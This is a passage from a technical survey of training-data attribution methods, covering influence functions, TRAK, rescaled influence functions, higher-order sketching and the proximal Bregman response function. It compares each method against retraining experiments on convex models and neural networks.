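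So for these models, correcting for the removed example's own curvature is enough to make cross-validation accurate in high dimensions. Attribution is harder, because cross-validation averages over all n examples and measures each example's effect on its own loss, which stays large in this regime. In least squares with p proportional to n, removing an example typically changes the prediction for an unrelated test input by only about 1/√n. An error that is negligible for cross-validation could still be much larger than that change.

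A classifier trained on fixed features, such as the final layer of a network whose other layers are frozen, can fit this framework. A network trained end to end doesn't, because its output isn't linear in its parameters.

### What TRAK's approximations cost

TRAK deals with that obstacle by turning the network into a linear model. It has three main steps:

1. Replace the network's output with its first-order expansion in the *parameters* around their trained values. This gives a model that is linear in its parameters, with the gradient of the output on each example as that example's input.
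2. Multiply these gradients by a random matrix to compress them from p coordinates to k.
3. Apply the ALO formula to the compressed model.

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, bound the error that each step introduces. They consider two extreme cases, one where the test example is identical to the removed training example and one where it is independent of the training data. Up to small factors, the leave-one-out effect on the model's output is of order ‖θ*‖²/n in the identical case and at most about ‖θ*‖/n in the independent case, where ‖θ*‖ is the length of the true parameter vector. They expect ‖θ*‖ to be large in large models, which would make the effect much larger in the identical case.

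Linearising the network causes an error as large as the effect in both cases. The linearised model still gives much larger scores to identical examples than to independent ones, but the scores have the wrong size, and more data doesn't correct this. The ALO step adds a negligible error, smaller than the effect by a factor of about √n.

Random projection from p coordinates to k causes a different problem. It multiplies the scores of identical examples by about k/p, but those of independent examples by about √(k/p). Projecting a million coordinates to 10,000 would therefore divide the scores of identical examples by about 100 and those of independent examples by about 10, so the ratio between them would shrink tenfold. To keep the two groups separated, k must be much larger than p/‖θ*‖².

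Tong and colleagues checked this by retraining a three-class classifier with 200 parameters. The table compares the weaker effects among identical examples with the stronger effects among independent ones. A ratio above 1 means the two groups are clearly separated.

| Score | Identical case, 5th percentile | Independent case, 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
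| Linearised model | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| ALO, no projection | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| TRAK, k = 0.5p | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| TRAK, k = 0.25p | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| TRAK, k = 0.1p | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

The linearised scores are 60% to 80% too large at these percentiles. The error comes from a wrong derivative, not from extending a correct one too far. The Hessian of the training loss has one part built from the gradients of the network's output and another built from the output's second derivatives. A linearised network has only the first part. If the classes in this three-class model are equally likely, the linearised Hessian is on average half the true one, which would double the predicted effects.

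TRAK also averages scores over several trained models. Tong and colleagues show that averaging complete scores over M models allows a smaller k, because only the product Mk has to be large. In practice, TRAK instead averages two factors of the score separately and multiplies the averages, which leaves a bias in the size of the scores that adding more models doesn't remove.

The small ALO error is consistent with the failure at p/n = 0.5 because the theorems bound the gradients and the curvature so that every leverage, and therefore p/n, goes to zero as n grows. The main theorems also require fewer parameters than examples, a well-conditioned Hessian, and training that reaches the minimum. Tong and colleagues verify their conditions on the model for networks with one hidden layer, but large networks often have more parameters than examples and rarely train to a minimum. For that case they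 only sketch a version with a ridge penalty. They report similar behaviour in experiments on CIFAR-10 images, where the assumptions may not hold.

### Higher derivatives of the whole training run

If a linear prediction in the data weights isn't accurate enough, one can add higher-order terms. Giordano and colleagues' higher-order paper does this for the infinitesimal jackknife and gives error bounds and an efficient algorithm, but leaves numerical experiments for future work. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) applies the idea to an entire training run. Its method assumes neither convexity nor convergence. It fixes the initialisation and the order of the data, so it predicts the single-model counterfactual.

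Let vᵢ = 1 − wᵢ be the share of example i that one removes. The Taylor series around ordinary training is

f(**1** − v) = f(**1**) + Σᵢ T⁽¹⁾ᵢvᵢ + Σᵢⱼ T⁽²⁾ᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ + …

The array T⁽¹⁾ is minus the influence function, and T⁽²⁾ describes how removing one example changes the effect of removing another. The array of order r has nʳ entries, so with a million examples even T⁽²⁾ has a trillion.

Gunn's *stability* assumption requires these arrays to shrink quickly. Write ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Then f is α-stable if

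‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B)/Bʳ for every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1

where α is a function that may be infinite for large B. The guarantee for deleting up to d examples uses only its value at B = 4√d. For one deletion, the arrays must shrink by a factor of about 4 with each order, and for 100 deletions by about 40.

This is stricter than requiring the output to change smoothly. A smooth function can have a bounded response in every direction and still have a large ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖, because the norm adds up the responses over very many directions.

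Computing the arrays in full would be too expensive, so Gunn estimates the sums that a prediction needs from random directions:

1. Draw a random vector ψ of length one, with n complex entries.
2. Run training with v = zψ, where z is a variable. Every number in the computation becomes a polynomial in z, cut off after degree s.
3. The coefficient of zʳ in the measurement is then the order-r term of the Taylor series in the direction ψ. Repeat for k directions and store the resulting models.
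4. To predict the effect of deleting a set D, multiply each coefficient by the r-th power of the overlap between ψ and D and by a known constant. Combine the k estimates for each order using a median of averages, and add up the orders.

Because the stored models carry polynomials in their parameters, one can choose the measurement after training. The directions must be complex for the estimates to be correct on average. If they were real, the squared entries for two different examples would both be positive, so the second-order term of one example would contribute to the prediction for deleting the other. The random phases of complex entries cancel this contribution on average.

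Gunn proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error for any set of up to d examples is at most ε·α(4√d). Ignoring smaller factors, precomputation takes log(1/δ)/ε² times as much compute as training, and the stored data take as much space as that many models. Each prediction takes the same multiple of the time needed to read the deleted set and evaluate the measurement once. The number of directions doesn't depend on n, but it can be very large. For ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, the formulas in the proof give about 80,000 directions, each with its own training run in polynomial arithmetic. Leaving out each image in the digit-classification example once would take fewer runs, 55,000, although the sketch also covers sets of examples and new measurements.

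The bound is also on the absolute error, and single leave-one-out effects are usually tiny. For the average of n numbers with standard deviation σ, ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is at most σ/n^(r/2), so the average is stable enough for deleting up to n/16 of the numbers. For one deletion, α(4) is about 4σ/√n, while the effect is typically only σ/n. The error bound is smaller than the effect only if ε is less than 1/(4√n), which takes more than 16n training runs. Retraining without each number in turn would take n. Even with a tighter proof, isolating one example would take more than about n random directions if the effects are of similar size, because each direction mixes the effects of all n examples. The sketch is better suited to examples with unusually large effects, or to groups whose effects add up.

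Gunn tested the stability assumption on microgpt, a very small language model, trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names with one name per step. To make training smoother, Gunn replaced the model's ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero, with the smooth GELU function. Gunn also raised a stabilising constant in the Adam optimiser from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻³ and moved it inside the square root. Such changes improve *metasmoothness*, which measures how smoothly a training run responds to data weights. Gunn used random directions to estimate ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ up to order 100, and the estimates fell faster than exponentially, as the stronger form of the assumption requires.

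Gunn then deleted the 18 names containing the letter "x" and measured the loss on the name "max". Gunn compared models retrained at removal shares from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, with Taylor approximations of different orders. The linear approximation wasn't accurate enough, but higher-order ones were. With a sketch of 500 directions, the second- and third-order predictions were again more accurate than the linear one, although they were noisier.

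This shows that a small network can meet the assumption when its training is modified to be smooth. Gunn calls the experiments extremely minimal and did not measure how ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ changes with the number of examples or parameters. If α grows with either, the error bound grows with it, and lowering ε to compensate increases the computation in proportion to α².

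## Retraining experiments on convex models

A convex training loss with an L2 penalty has exactly one minimum, so removing a training example has a single true effect on the fitted model. With a few thousand parameters, one can also compute the derivative almost exactly. Any gap between the prediction and the retrained model is then nearly all linearisation error, provided both reflect the same change to training. Most of these experiments use logistic regression, whose loss is convex but not quadratic, so the exact formulas for linear regression can't give the result in advance.

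### Handwritten digits

The usual starting point is Koh and Liang's 2017 comparison. They trained a logistic regression on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to sort images into ten classes. The model had 7,840 parameters, one for each combination of pixel and digit.

Koh and Liang picked one test image that the model misclassified and predicted how removing each training image would change the loss on it. They took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects, positive or negative, and retrained the model without each one in turn. They report that the predicted and actual changes matched closely and that the trend held more broadly. They show the match in a scatter plot but give no correlation or average error for this model.

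For these predictions they solved the linear system exactly with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that never forms the Hessian. They also tried a random estimate that needs less computation because it uses only one training image per step. Ten repeats of 5,000 steps also gave accurate predictions, although that is fewer steps than there are training images. A single repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

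The conditions favoured the linear prediction. If we count leverage as in linear regression, its average can't exceed 7,840/55,000, or about 0.14, and the L2 penalty lowers it further. Koh and Liang also selected the 500 images by their *predicted* effects, so the plot shows whether large predictions are right, but not whether other images have large true effects and small predicted ones, like the distant point in the five-point regression.

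### Fixing the counterfactual before measuring the error

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that attribution methods often disagree because they answer different questions, not because one of them approximates badly. They fix three things before they measure any error:

- the measurement, such as the loss on a test image;
- the change to the training example, such as removing it or giving it more weight;
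- the process that turns this change into new parameters, such as one gradient step or full re-optimisation.

They then compare an approximation only with an exact calculation that makes the same three choices.

Li and colleagues' main test uses logistic regression with an L2 penalty on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Each run has 20,000 training images, of which 1,000 are candidates for reweighting, and 1,000 test images as queries. They refined the trained parameters until the gradient's norm was below 10⁻¹², so incomplete training contributes almost nothing to the results. For each query, they ranked the candidates by their effect and compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. They averaged over queries and repeated the experiment with three random draws of the data.

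One experiment isolated linearisation error by adding weight α to a candidate's loss, finding the new minimum with Newton's method, and comparing the true change with the inverse-Hessian prediction for the same α. The true and predicted rankings agreed less and less as α grew from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

A separate experiment tested the measurement alone by replacing re-optimisation with a single gradient step on the candidate. The new parameters are then known exactly, so the only approximation is treating the measurement as linear in the parameters. When the measurement was the loss, agreement fell as the step size grew. Agreement stayed high when the measurement was the logit, the model's raw score for a class, because the logit in logistic regression is linear in the parameters.

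### Adding weight and removing an example

Li and colleagues also compared the exact effects of adding weight to an example and of removing it. If the output were linear in the data weights, the two effects would have opposite signs and proportional sizes, so they would rank the candidates identically after a change of sign. Any difference in ranking therefore comes from curvature.

| Added weight α | Kendall's τ with removal | Overlap in top 5% | Same sign |
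|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.980 | 0.941 | 0.784 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.964 | 0.899 | 0.782 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.914 | 0.794 | 0.775 |
| 10⁻² | 0.842 | 0.683 | 0.763 |
| 10⁻¹ | 0.771 | 0.593 | 0.749 |

If the training loss is an average, as the small penalty of 10⁻⁴ suggests, each image has a weight of 1/20,000. An α of 10⁻⁵ then adds a fifth of a copy of an image, and an α of 10⁻¹ adds 2,000 copies. The drop to 0.771 therefore reflects a far larger change than leaving one image out, so it doesn't measure the error of a leave-one-out prediction.

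The row for 10⁻⁵ is more relevant. A fifth of an image is a small step, so the ranking should be close to the influence function's. A τ of 0.980 means that 99% of pairs are in the same order, which suggests that the linear prediction ranks single removals very well on this model.

The signs agree much less often, for only 78% of candidates even at the smallest α. A shift common to all candidates would produce this pattern, because it preserves the ranking but can change the sign of small effects. One possible source is that retraining averages the loss over the remaining images, which slightly weakens the penalty and moves the model in the same direction whichever image is missing. Someone who wants to know whether an image helps or harms a prediction needs the sign as well as the ranking.

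### Loss, logit or margin

The choice of measurement can change the ranking even when there is no approximation at all. Li and colleagues took one gradient step on each candidate and recorded the exact change in several measurements of the same query:

- Ranking by the loss and ranking by the logit of the query's class gave a τ of only 0.408, so about 30% of pairs swapped order.
- The hard margin, which subtracts the highest logit among the other classes, agreed better with the loss, at 0.747.
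- The soft margin, which replaces that highest logit with a smooth combination of all the others, gave exactly the same ranking as the loss.

The soft margin agrees perfectly with the loss because it always rises when the loss falls. The correct class's logit has no such relation to the loss. For example, if a step raises that logit by 0.2 and a rival class's logit by 0.5, the step appears helpful when measured by the correct class's logit, even though the margin over that rival shrinks by 0.3.

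These figures come from single gradient steps, so the disagreement after full retraining could be larger or smaller. The training process also makes a big difference. Five gradient steps ranked candidates much like one step did (τ = 0.957), but the inverse-Hessian prediction, which Li and colleagues computed with a damping of 0.01, was almost unrelated to the one-step ranking (τ = 0.043). A method that scores examples by gradient similarity can therefore accurately predict the effect of one gradient step and still fail a leave-one-out test.

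### Rescaled influence functions

The digit classifier had about seven training images per parameter. *Rescaled Influence Functions*, also by Rubinstein and Hopkins, tests the linear prediction on models where the number of parameters is much closer to the number of training examples and sometimes exceeds it. *Newfluence* concludes that influence functions cannot reliably serve their purpose in this regime.

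The linear prediction comes out too small there because its Hessian still includes the curvature of the removed examples, which is a large share of the total when examples are few. A Newton step for the whole group corrects for this but gives up additivity. A rescaled influence function keeps additivity by taking the Newton step for each example on its own and summing these steps over the group. For logistic regression with two classes, each step is the linear prediction divided by 1 − hᵢ, with

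hᵢ = p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

where p̂ᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to one of the two classes. Computing hᵢ takes one product with the inverse Hessian that the linear prediction already uses, and Rubinstein and Hopkins found the extra running time negligible. Because the scores add up, one can also find the group of k examples with the largest predicted effect by taking the k largest scores.

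The method corrects for each example's own curvature but ignores overlaps between the examples in a group. Suppose a model estimates a separate average for each set of three numbers, and one set is 0, 3 and 9, with an average of 4.

| Removed | Linear prediction | Rescaled prediction | True change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 3 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 5 |

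The rescaled prediction is exact for a single removal, and it would stay exact if we removed one number from each of many sets. When we remove two numbers from the same set, it predicts only half the change, because we calculate each correction as if the other number were still there. A full Newton step for the pair would give 5.

Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the rescaled prediction stays close to the Newton step when such overlaps are small and the group isn't too large. For least squares with normally distributed inputs and p parameters, the share of the data removed must be well below 1/√p, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 2,048 parameters, 1/√p is about 2%.

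### Six classification tasks

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared both methods with retraining on six two-class tasks. For five of them, they ran the raw images, sounds or texts through a frozen pretrained neural network and fitted a logistic regression to its outputs. For the sixth, a spam task, they fitted the regression to word counts. They trained each regression with a very strict stopping rule to make sure it reached the minimum.

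For each removal rule, they built 40 groups ranging from 0.1% to 5% of the training data. Some groups were random, some contained examples with similar features, and others came from the examples with the highest or lowest influence scores. After each removal, they measured the change in three quantities: the total predicted probability of one class on a set of test examples, the total loss on those examples, and the loss on the original training set including the removed examples (the *self-loss*).

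Scatter plots of predicted against actual effects show the errors, but no error value is given for each dataset. On the five tasks in the main comparison, the rescaled predictions lay close to the line of perfect agreement in nearly every case, while the linear predictions typically underestimated the actual effects. The sixth task, film reviews, was used to vary the number of examples.

| Task | Features | Examples | Features per example | Result |
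|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural or artificial sounds | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 | Rescaled closer, but with visible errors |
| Cats or dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 | Linear can order groups wrongly; rescaled accurate |
| Cars or trucks | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 | Linear typically too small; rescaled close |
| Dogs or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 | Linear accurate only with a strong penalty |
| Spam or genuine email | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 | Linear typically too small; rescaled close |
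| Positive or negative film reviews | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 | Similar with ample data; linear worsens as data shrink |

For the film reviews, Rubinstein and Hopkins trained on progressively smaller random samples, and the linear prediction became less accurate as the number of examples approached the number of features. The rescaled prediction remained much more accurate, though it also had visible errors on some samples. For the dogs and fish, they varied the strength of the penalty instead. A strong penalty supplies most of the curvature, and removing examples doesn't change that contribution, so the two methods agree.

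They evaluated each measurement exactly at the predicted parameters, as in the plug-in estimator. Linearising the measurements instead gave much the same results. Most of the error came from predicting the parameters, unlike in the example with the squared error of a mean.

These results also explain why influence functions often correlate well with true effects while underestimating them, a question raised in a 2019 study of group removals by Koh and co-authors. If all examples have similar leverage, every linear prediction falls short by a similar factor, so the predictions still rank the effects correctly. But in the cats and dogs experiment, groups chosen by different rules had very different ratios of predicted to actual effect, so in one comparison a group with a larger predicted effect could have a smaller true effect.

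Underestimation matters when searching for poisoned data. Rubinstein and Hopkins gave a test image of a car or truck the wrong label and added it to the training set. They then trained the model and predicted how much removing that image would change the model's logit for the same image. The linear prediction tended to be too small, and the rescaled one was much closer. An attacker can exploit this underestimation by adding examples with high leverage, whose influence the linear prediction understates most. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect the rescaled version to be a secure general defence either.

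### What convexity guarantees

Strict convexity guarantees that a minimum is unique, but not that the loss is smooth there. Koh and Liang tested a non-smooth case with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that minimises the hinge loss max(0, 1 − s), where s increases as an example moves further onto the correct side of the boundary. The hinge loss is convex, and the L2 penalty makes the minimum unique, but the loss has a kink at s = 1.

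The classifier was trained with a hinge loss to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and the derivatives at the loss's kink were set to zero. The 100 training images with the most influence on one misclassified test image were then removed, one at a time. The linear prediction greatly overestimated the resulting changes. The hinge loss is linear on both sides of the kink, so its second derivative is zero there, however close an example is to the kink. The only curvature left in H comes from the penalty, so the formula overestimates how far the parameters move when an example is removed.

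Koh and Liang then computed the influence with a smooth substitute for the hinge loss, t·log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)), but kept the parameters they had trained with the original. The predictions' correlation with the true changes in the hinge loss was 0.95 at t = 0.001 and still 0.91 at t = 0.1. This suggests that the hinge loss's missing curvature was the main cause of the error.

In their 2026 paper on Newton steps, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove error bounds for models with convex losses. The bounds require strong convexity and smoothness only in a neighbourhood of the first Newton step. For logistic regression with normally distributed features, their upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors.

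For a neural network, even the local conditions may fail. Li and colleagues repeated their comparison of adding weight to a training image and removing it on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, re-optimising from the trained parameters. The rankings were almost unrelated, with a τ of −0.052 for α = 10⁻³ and 0.060 for α = 10⁻¹, compared with 0.914 and 0.771 on FashionMNIST. The signs agreed for only 5% and 11% of candidates, far below chance. One explanation is that the network had not reached a minimum, so re-optimising continued the original training and moved the loss in the same direction whether an image gained weight or was removed.

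## Retraining experiments on neural networks with approximate derivatives

The inverse-Hessian formula gives the exact derivative when training ends at the only minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss. Neural networks rarely meet this condition, so researchers modify the formula before applying it to them.

### Where the formula breaks down

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit its data in many ways, and its starting point affects which fit it reaches. A linear model with two parameters already shows the problem. Example A has input (1, 0) and label 1, example B has input (1, 1) and label 3, and gradient descent starts at (0, 0). Training on both examples ends at (1, 2), which fits them perfectly. Now remove B:

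- Retraining from (0, 0), a *cold start*, ends at (1, 0), and the model's output for B's input falls from 3 to 1.
- Continuing from (1, 2), a *warm start*, changes nothing, because the model already fits A.

The gradient of B's loss is zero at (1, 2), so a prediction computed from that gradient is also zero. This matches the warm-start result but captures none of the cold-start effect.

Training also often stops before it reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The derivation of the formula assumes that the training gradient is zero. When training stops early, the gradient isn't zero, so further training would move the parameters even if we removed no examples.

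The Hessian may also have no usable inverse. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the formula divides the gradient by the curvature. A curvature of zero makes the division impossible, and a curvature of one millionth multiplies the gradient by a million. A negative curvature, which a non-convex loss can have, reverses the direction of the predicted change.

### Gauss–Newton, damping and Kronecker factors

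The Gauss–Newton matrix G is the Hessian of the loss when the network is linearised in its parameters, as in TRAK, so it omits the second derivatives of the network's outputs. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, G has no negative eigenvalues. For common losses G equals the Fisher information matrix, so using G can leave the lasting relative error that Lev and Wilson found with the Fisher matrix.

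Damping adds a positive number λ to every eigenvalue, which makes the matrix invertible. It also shrinks the predicted change, multiplying it by σ/(σ + λ) in a direction with curvature σ. With λ = 0.001, a direction with curvature 0.1 keeps 99% of its predicted change, one with curvature 0.001 keeps half, and one with curvature 0.00001 keeps 1%.

Even with these changes, the matrix is too large to store for most networks. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, review two ways around this. LiSSA, the random iterative estimate that Koh and Liang used, needs only products of the matrix with a vector, but it can take thousands of steps. Kronecker-factored approximations (K-FAC) instead give the matrix a simpler structure in two steps:

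1. Treat each layer separately, ignoring how a change in one layer's weights alters the curvature for another's.
2. Within a layer, the gradient of each weight is an input to the layer times a gradient at the layer's output. Assume these two factors are unrelated, so that the layer's matrix splits into one small matrix for the inputs and another for the output gradients.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each and can be inverted separately.

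The second assumption can be badly wrong. For example, a layer with a single weight might have input 2 and output gradient 0 on half the examples, and input 0 and output gradient 2 on the other half. The weight's gradient is then always zero, so its curvature in G is also zero. K-FAC instead multiplies the average squared input (2) by the average squared output gradient (2) and gets 4. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's principal directions but measures the curvature along each one from the actual gradients, which gives the correct value of zero here. In larger layers, the directions can still be wrong.

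### The claim that influence functions are fragile

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining and found that the two often disagreed in deep networks. The accuracy of the estimates depended on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay (an L2 penalty on the parameters), the method for computing the inverse-Hessian product, and the choice of test example.

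Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accepted the disagreement but disputed this conclusion, arguing that influence estimates for neural networks accurately predict something other than retraining. They also objected to earlier analyses' use of strong regularisation or training to convergence to bring retraining closer to the theory, because people don't normally train networks that way.

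### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues call this other quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not it had converged. Write zⱼ(θ) for the network's output on training example j, and Lⱼ(z) for the loss on that example as a function of the output, so that ℓⱼ(θ) = Lⱼ(zⱼ(θ)). The Bregman divergence

Dⱼ(z, zˢ) = Lⱼ(z) − Lⱼ(zˢ) − ∇Lⱼ(zˢ)ᵀ(z − zˢ)

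measures how far an output z has moved from the trained network's output zˢ. It is the loss minus its tangent at zˢ. For squared error it is just the squared distance between the two outputs, and the label drops out.

With the loss summed over examples, the PBRF for lowering the weight of example i by ε is the θ that minimises

Σⱼ Dⱼ(zⱼ(θ), zⱼ(θˢ)) − ε ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Setting ε = 1 removes example i fully. The first term penalises changes in the outputs on the training data, the second rewards a higher loss on example i, and the third penalises changes in the parameters. Bae and colleagues average the loss, which divides both ε and λ by n.

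The derivative of the PBRF follows from the same argument as for a true minimum. At ε = 0, θˢ minimises the objective, because the divergences and the parameter penalty are both zero there and can't be negative. For small ε the gradient stays at zero:

Σⱼ ∇Dⱼ − ε∇ℓᵢ(θ) + λ(θ − θˢ) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to ε at ε = 0. The divergence has zero slope at zˢ, so the second derivatives of the network's outputs get multiplied by zero. Only the Gauss–Newton part of the curvature remains, and

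dθ/dε = (G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θˢ)

This is the damped influence formula, so the Gauss–Newton matrix and the damping are both exact for the PBRF. The derivation doesn't require θˢ to minimise the training loss. The same argument fails for retraining from scratch, because θˢ doesn't satisfy the stationarity condition of the real training loss and a new run may end near a different minimum.

A test by Bae and colleagues is consistent with this. They computed influence on four datasets with both the Gauss–Newton matrix and the true Hessian, and the true Hessian gave a lower rank correlation with the PBRF on all four. On the Concrete dataset, the correlation was 0.94 with the Gauss–Newton matrix and 0.71 with the true Hessian.

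The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 shows how early stopping makes these quantities differ. Full training gives 4, but suppose that training stopped at 2 and we then remove the 10, with no damping.

| Calculation | Change from 2 |
|---|---|
| Continue training without the 10 | +0.5 |
| Continue training on all five numbers | +2.0 |
| Difference between those two runs | −1.5 |
| PBRF | −2.0 |
| Influence formula at 2 | −1.6 |

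In the first row, removing the largest number appears to raise the mean, but the rise comes from finishing the training. The PBRF excludes this effect and has the right sign, but it overstates the size because it uses the distance from the 10 to the stopping point, which is 8, instead of the distance to the final mean, which is 6. The influence formula falls 20% short of the PBRF, which is the linearisation error expected for a leverage of 0.2.

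### Splitting the gap into five terms

Bae and colleagues measured what separates leave-one-out retraining from the influence formula by changing one thing at a time. For each of 20 randomly chosen training examples, they computed six sets of parameters:

1. Retrain from the original initialisation without the example.
2. Start from θˢ instead and continue training without the example. The difference from the previous result is the *warm-start gap*.
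3. Add the damping penalty to the objective. The difference is the *proximity gap*.
4. Replace the training loss with the Bregman divergences, which gives the PBRF. The difference is the *non-convergence gap*.
5. Replace the PBRF with its first-order approximation, found by optimisation. The difference is the *linearisation error*.
6. Compute the influence formula with LiSSA. The difference is the *solver error*.

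Each difference is the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data. This distance depends on the scale and number of the outputs, so the values can be compared within a row of the table but not between tasks.

| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
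| Multilayer perceptron, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
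| Transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The multilayer perceptrons are networks of fully connected layers, the autoencoder compresses and reconstructs images, and LeNet, AlexNet, VGG13 and ResNet-20 are convolutional image classifiers. The warm-start and non-convergence gaps are usually the largest terms. For AlexNet, however, the warm-start gap accounts for almost the whole difference. Linearisation error is negligible for most models, but in the transformer, a two-layer language model, it is about a twelfth of the non-convergence gap. On CIFAR-10, the linearisation error of the four convolutional networks is again at most 0.001, while their proximity gaps range from 4.4 to 6.5.

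The first three terms come from comparing different counterfactuals, and the solver error comes from computing the derivative inaccurately. Only the fourth term is linearisation error, and it measures the error from linearising the PBRF. Bae and colleagues didn't measure how much the result of retraining from scratch curves as an example's weight falls from 1 to 0. Any such curvature would be included in the warm-start gap, along with the effects of starting from different parameters. Their table therefore doesn't establish that the retrained output is nearly linear in the data weights.

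The small linearisation errors should also be compared with the size of the effect. Removing one example under the PBRF barely changes the outputs on the training set, so even predicting no change could give a small error. Correlations between predicted and actual changes in test loss are more informative. The table gives these for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, with the rank correlation first and the Pearson correlation second.

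| Network | PBRF | Warm-start retraining | Cold-start retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.35 / 0.22 | 0.01 / −0.55 |
| LeNet | 0.52 / 0.93 | 0.25 / 0.32 | 0.12 / −0.19 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.51 | −0.08 / −0.16 |
| VGG13 | 0.77 / 0.98 | −0.51 / −0.28 | −0.07 / 0.45 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.09 / 0.02 | −0.06 / 0.09 |

Influence estimates predict the PBRF far better than they predict either kind of retraining, but the agreement is uneven. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation is 0.93 but the rank correlation is only 0.52, which can happen when one or two large effects dominate. With only 20 removals, a rank correlation below about 0.45 could plausibly be due to chance, so the cold-start rank correlations are compatible with a weak relationship or none.

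The cold-start comparison was also demanding. Bae and colleagues trained the cold-start networks for 50% more epochs than the original network, so that every version had the same total training. The change in test loss therefore includes the effect of the extra training.

They then varied the settings of a multilayer perceptron. Wider networks had less linearisation error, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. Stronger weight decay reduced the overall discrepancy, as Basu and co-authors had found. Contrary to that earlier work, depth had no strong effect. Stronger damping lowered both the linearisation and solver errors but raised the proximity gap, so a larger λ can make the formula match the PBRF more closely while taking the PBRF further from retraining.

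Bae and colleagues argue that common uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need exact retraining effects. They gave random labels to a tenth of an MNIST training set and ranked examples by how much removing each one changed its own loss under the PBRF. Checking the top 20% found over 80% of the wrong labels. But mislabelled examples tend to have large gradients, so a score can find them without accurately predicting the effect of removing any example. Predicting what a model would have learned without a document still requires the effect of retraining, which close agreement with the PBRF doesn't provide.

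### Further training as the reference

The PBRF uses an objective that no one would choose for training a model. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) object that it was designed to be close to influence functions. They propose continuing ordinary training from the final model twice, once on all the data and once without example i. The reference is the difference between the two measurements, averaged over random data orders. In the example of the mean, this is the −1.5 in the third row.

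The argument starts from who carries out the attribution. Someone who downloads a published model often has neither the training code nor the intermediate checkpoints, so they can't repeat the original run. They can still measure how sensitive the finished model is to a training example, but not how much that example contributed during training.

Bae and colleagues had tried a similar comparison with multilayer perceptrons. They ran two warm-start trainings, one with the example and one without it, and used the difference between the final parameters. The rank correlation with influence estimates was between 0.52 and 0.75 on four datasets, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for a single warm start. Subtracting the effect of longer training removed much of the disagreement, though the PBRF still matched the estimates better, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88.

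Wei and colleagues derive several attribution methods as approximations to further training. If the training loss is replaced by a straight line plus a penalty on moving, the predicted effect is proportional to the dot product of the training and test gradients. This score is known as Grad-Dot. Adding the loss's curvature gives the inverse-Hessian formula with an extra term:

(H + λI)⁻¹(∇ℓᵢ(θˢ) + ∇²ℓᵢ(θˢ)Δ)

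Here Δ is the estimated parameter change from further training on all the data. The extra term accounts for how the removed example's gradient changes during that training. Existing methods omit this term, which is harmless only when the model has nearly converged. For the mean stopped at 2, Δ is +2, and the corrected formula gives −1.2 instead of −1.6. This equals the linear prediction from the fully trained mean, and the remaining gap to −1.5 is linearisation error.

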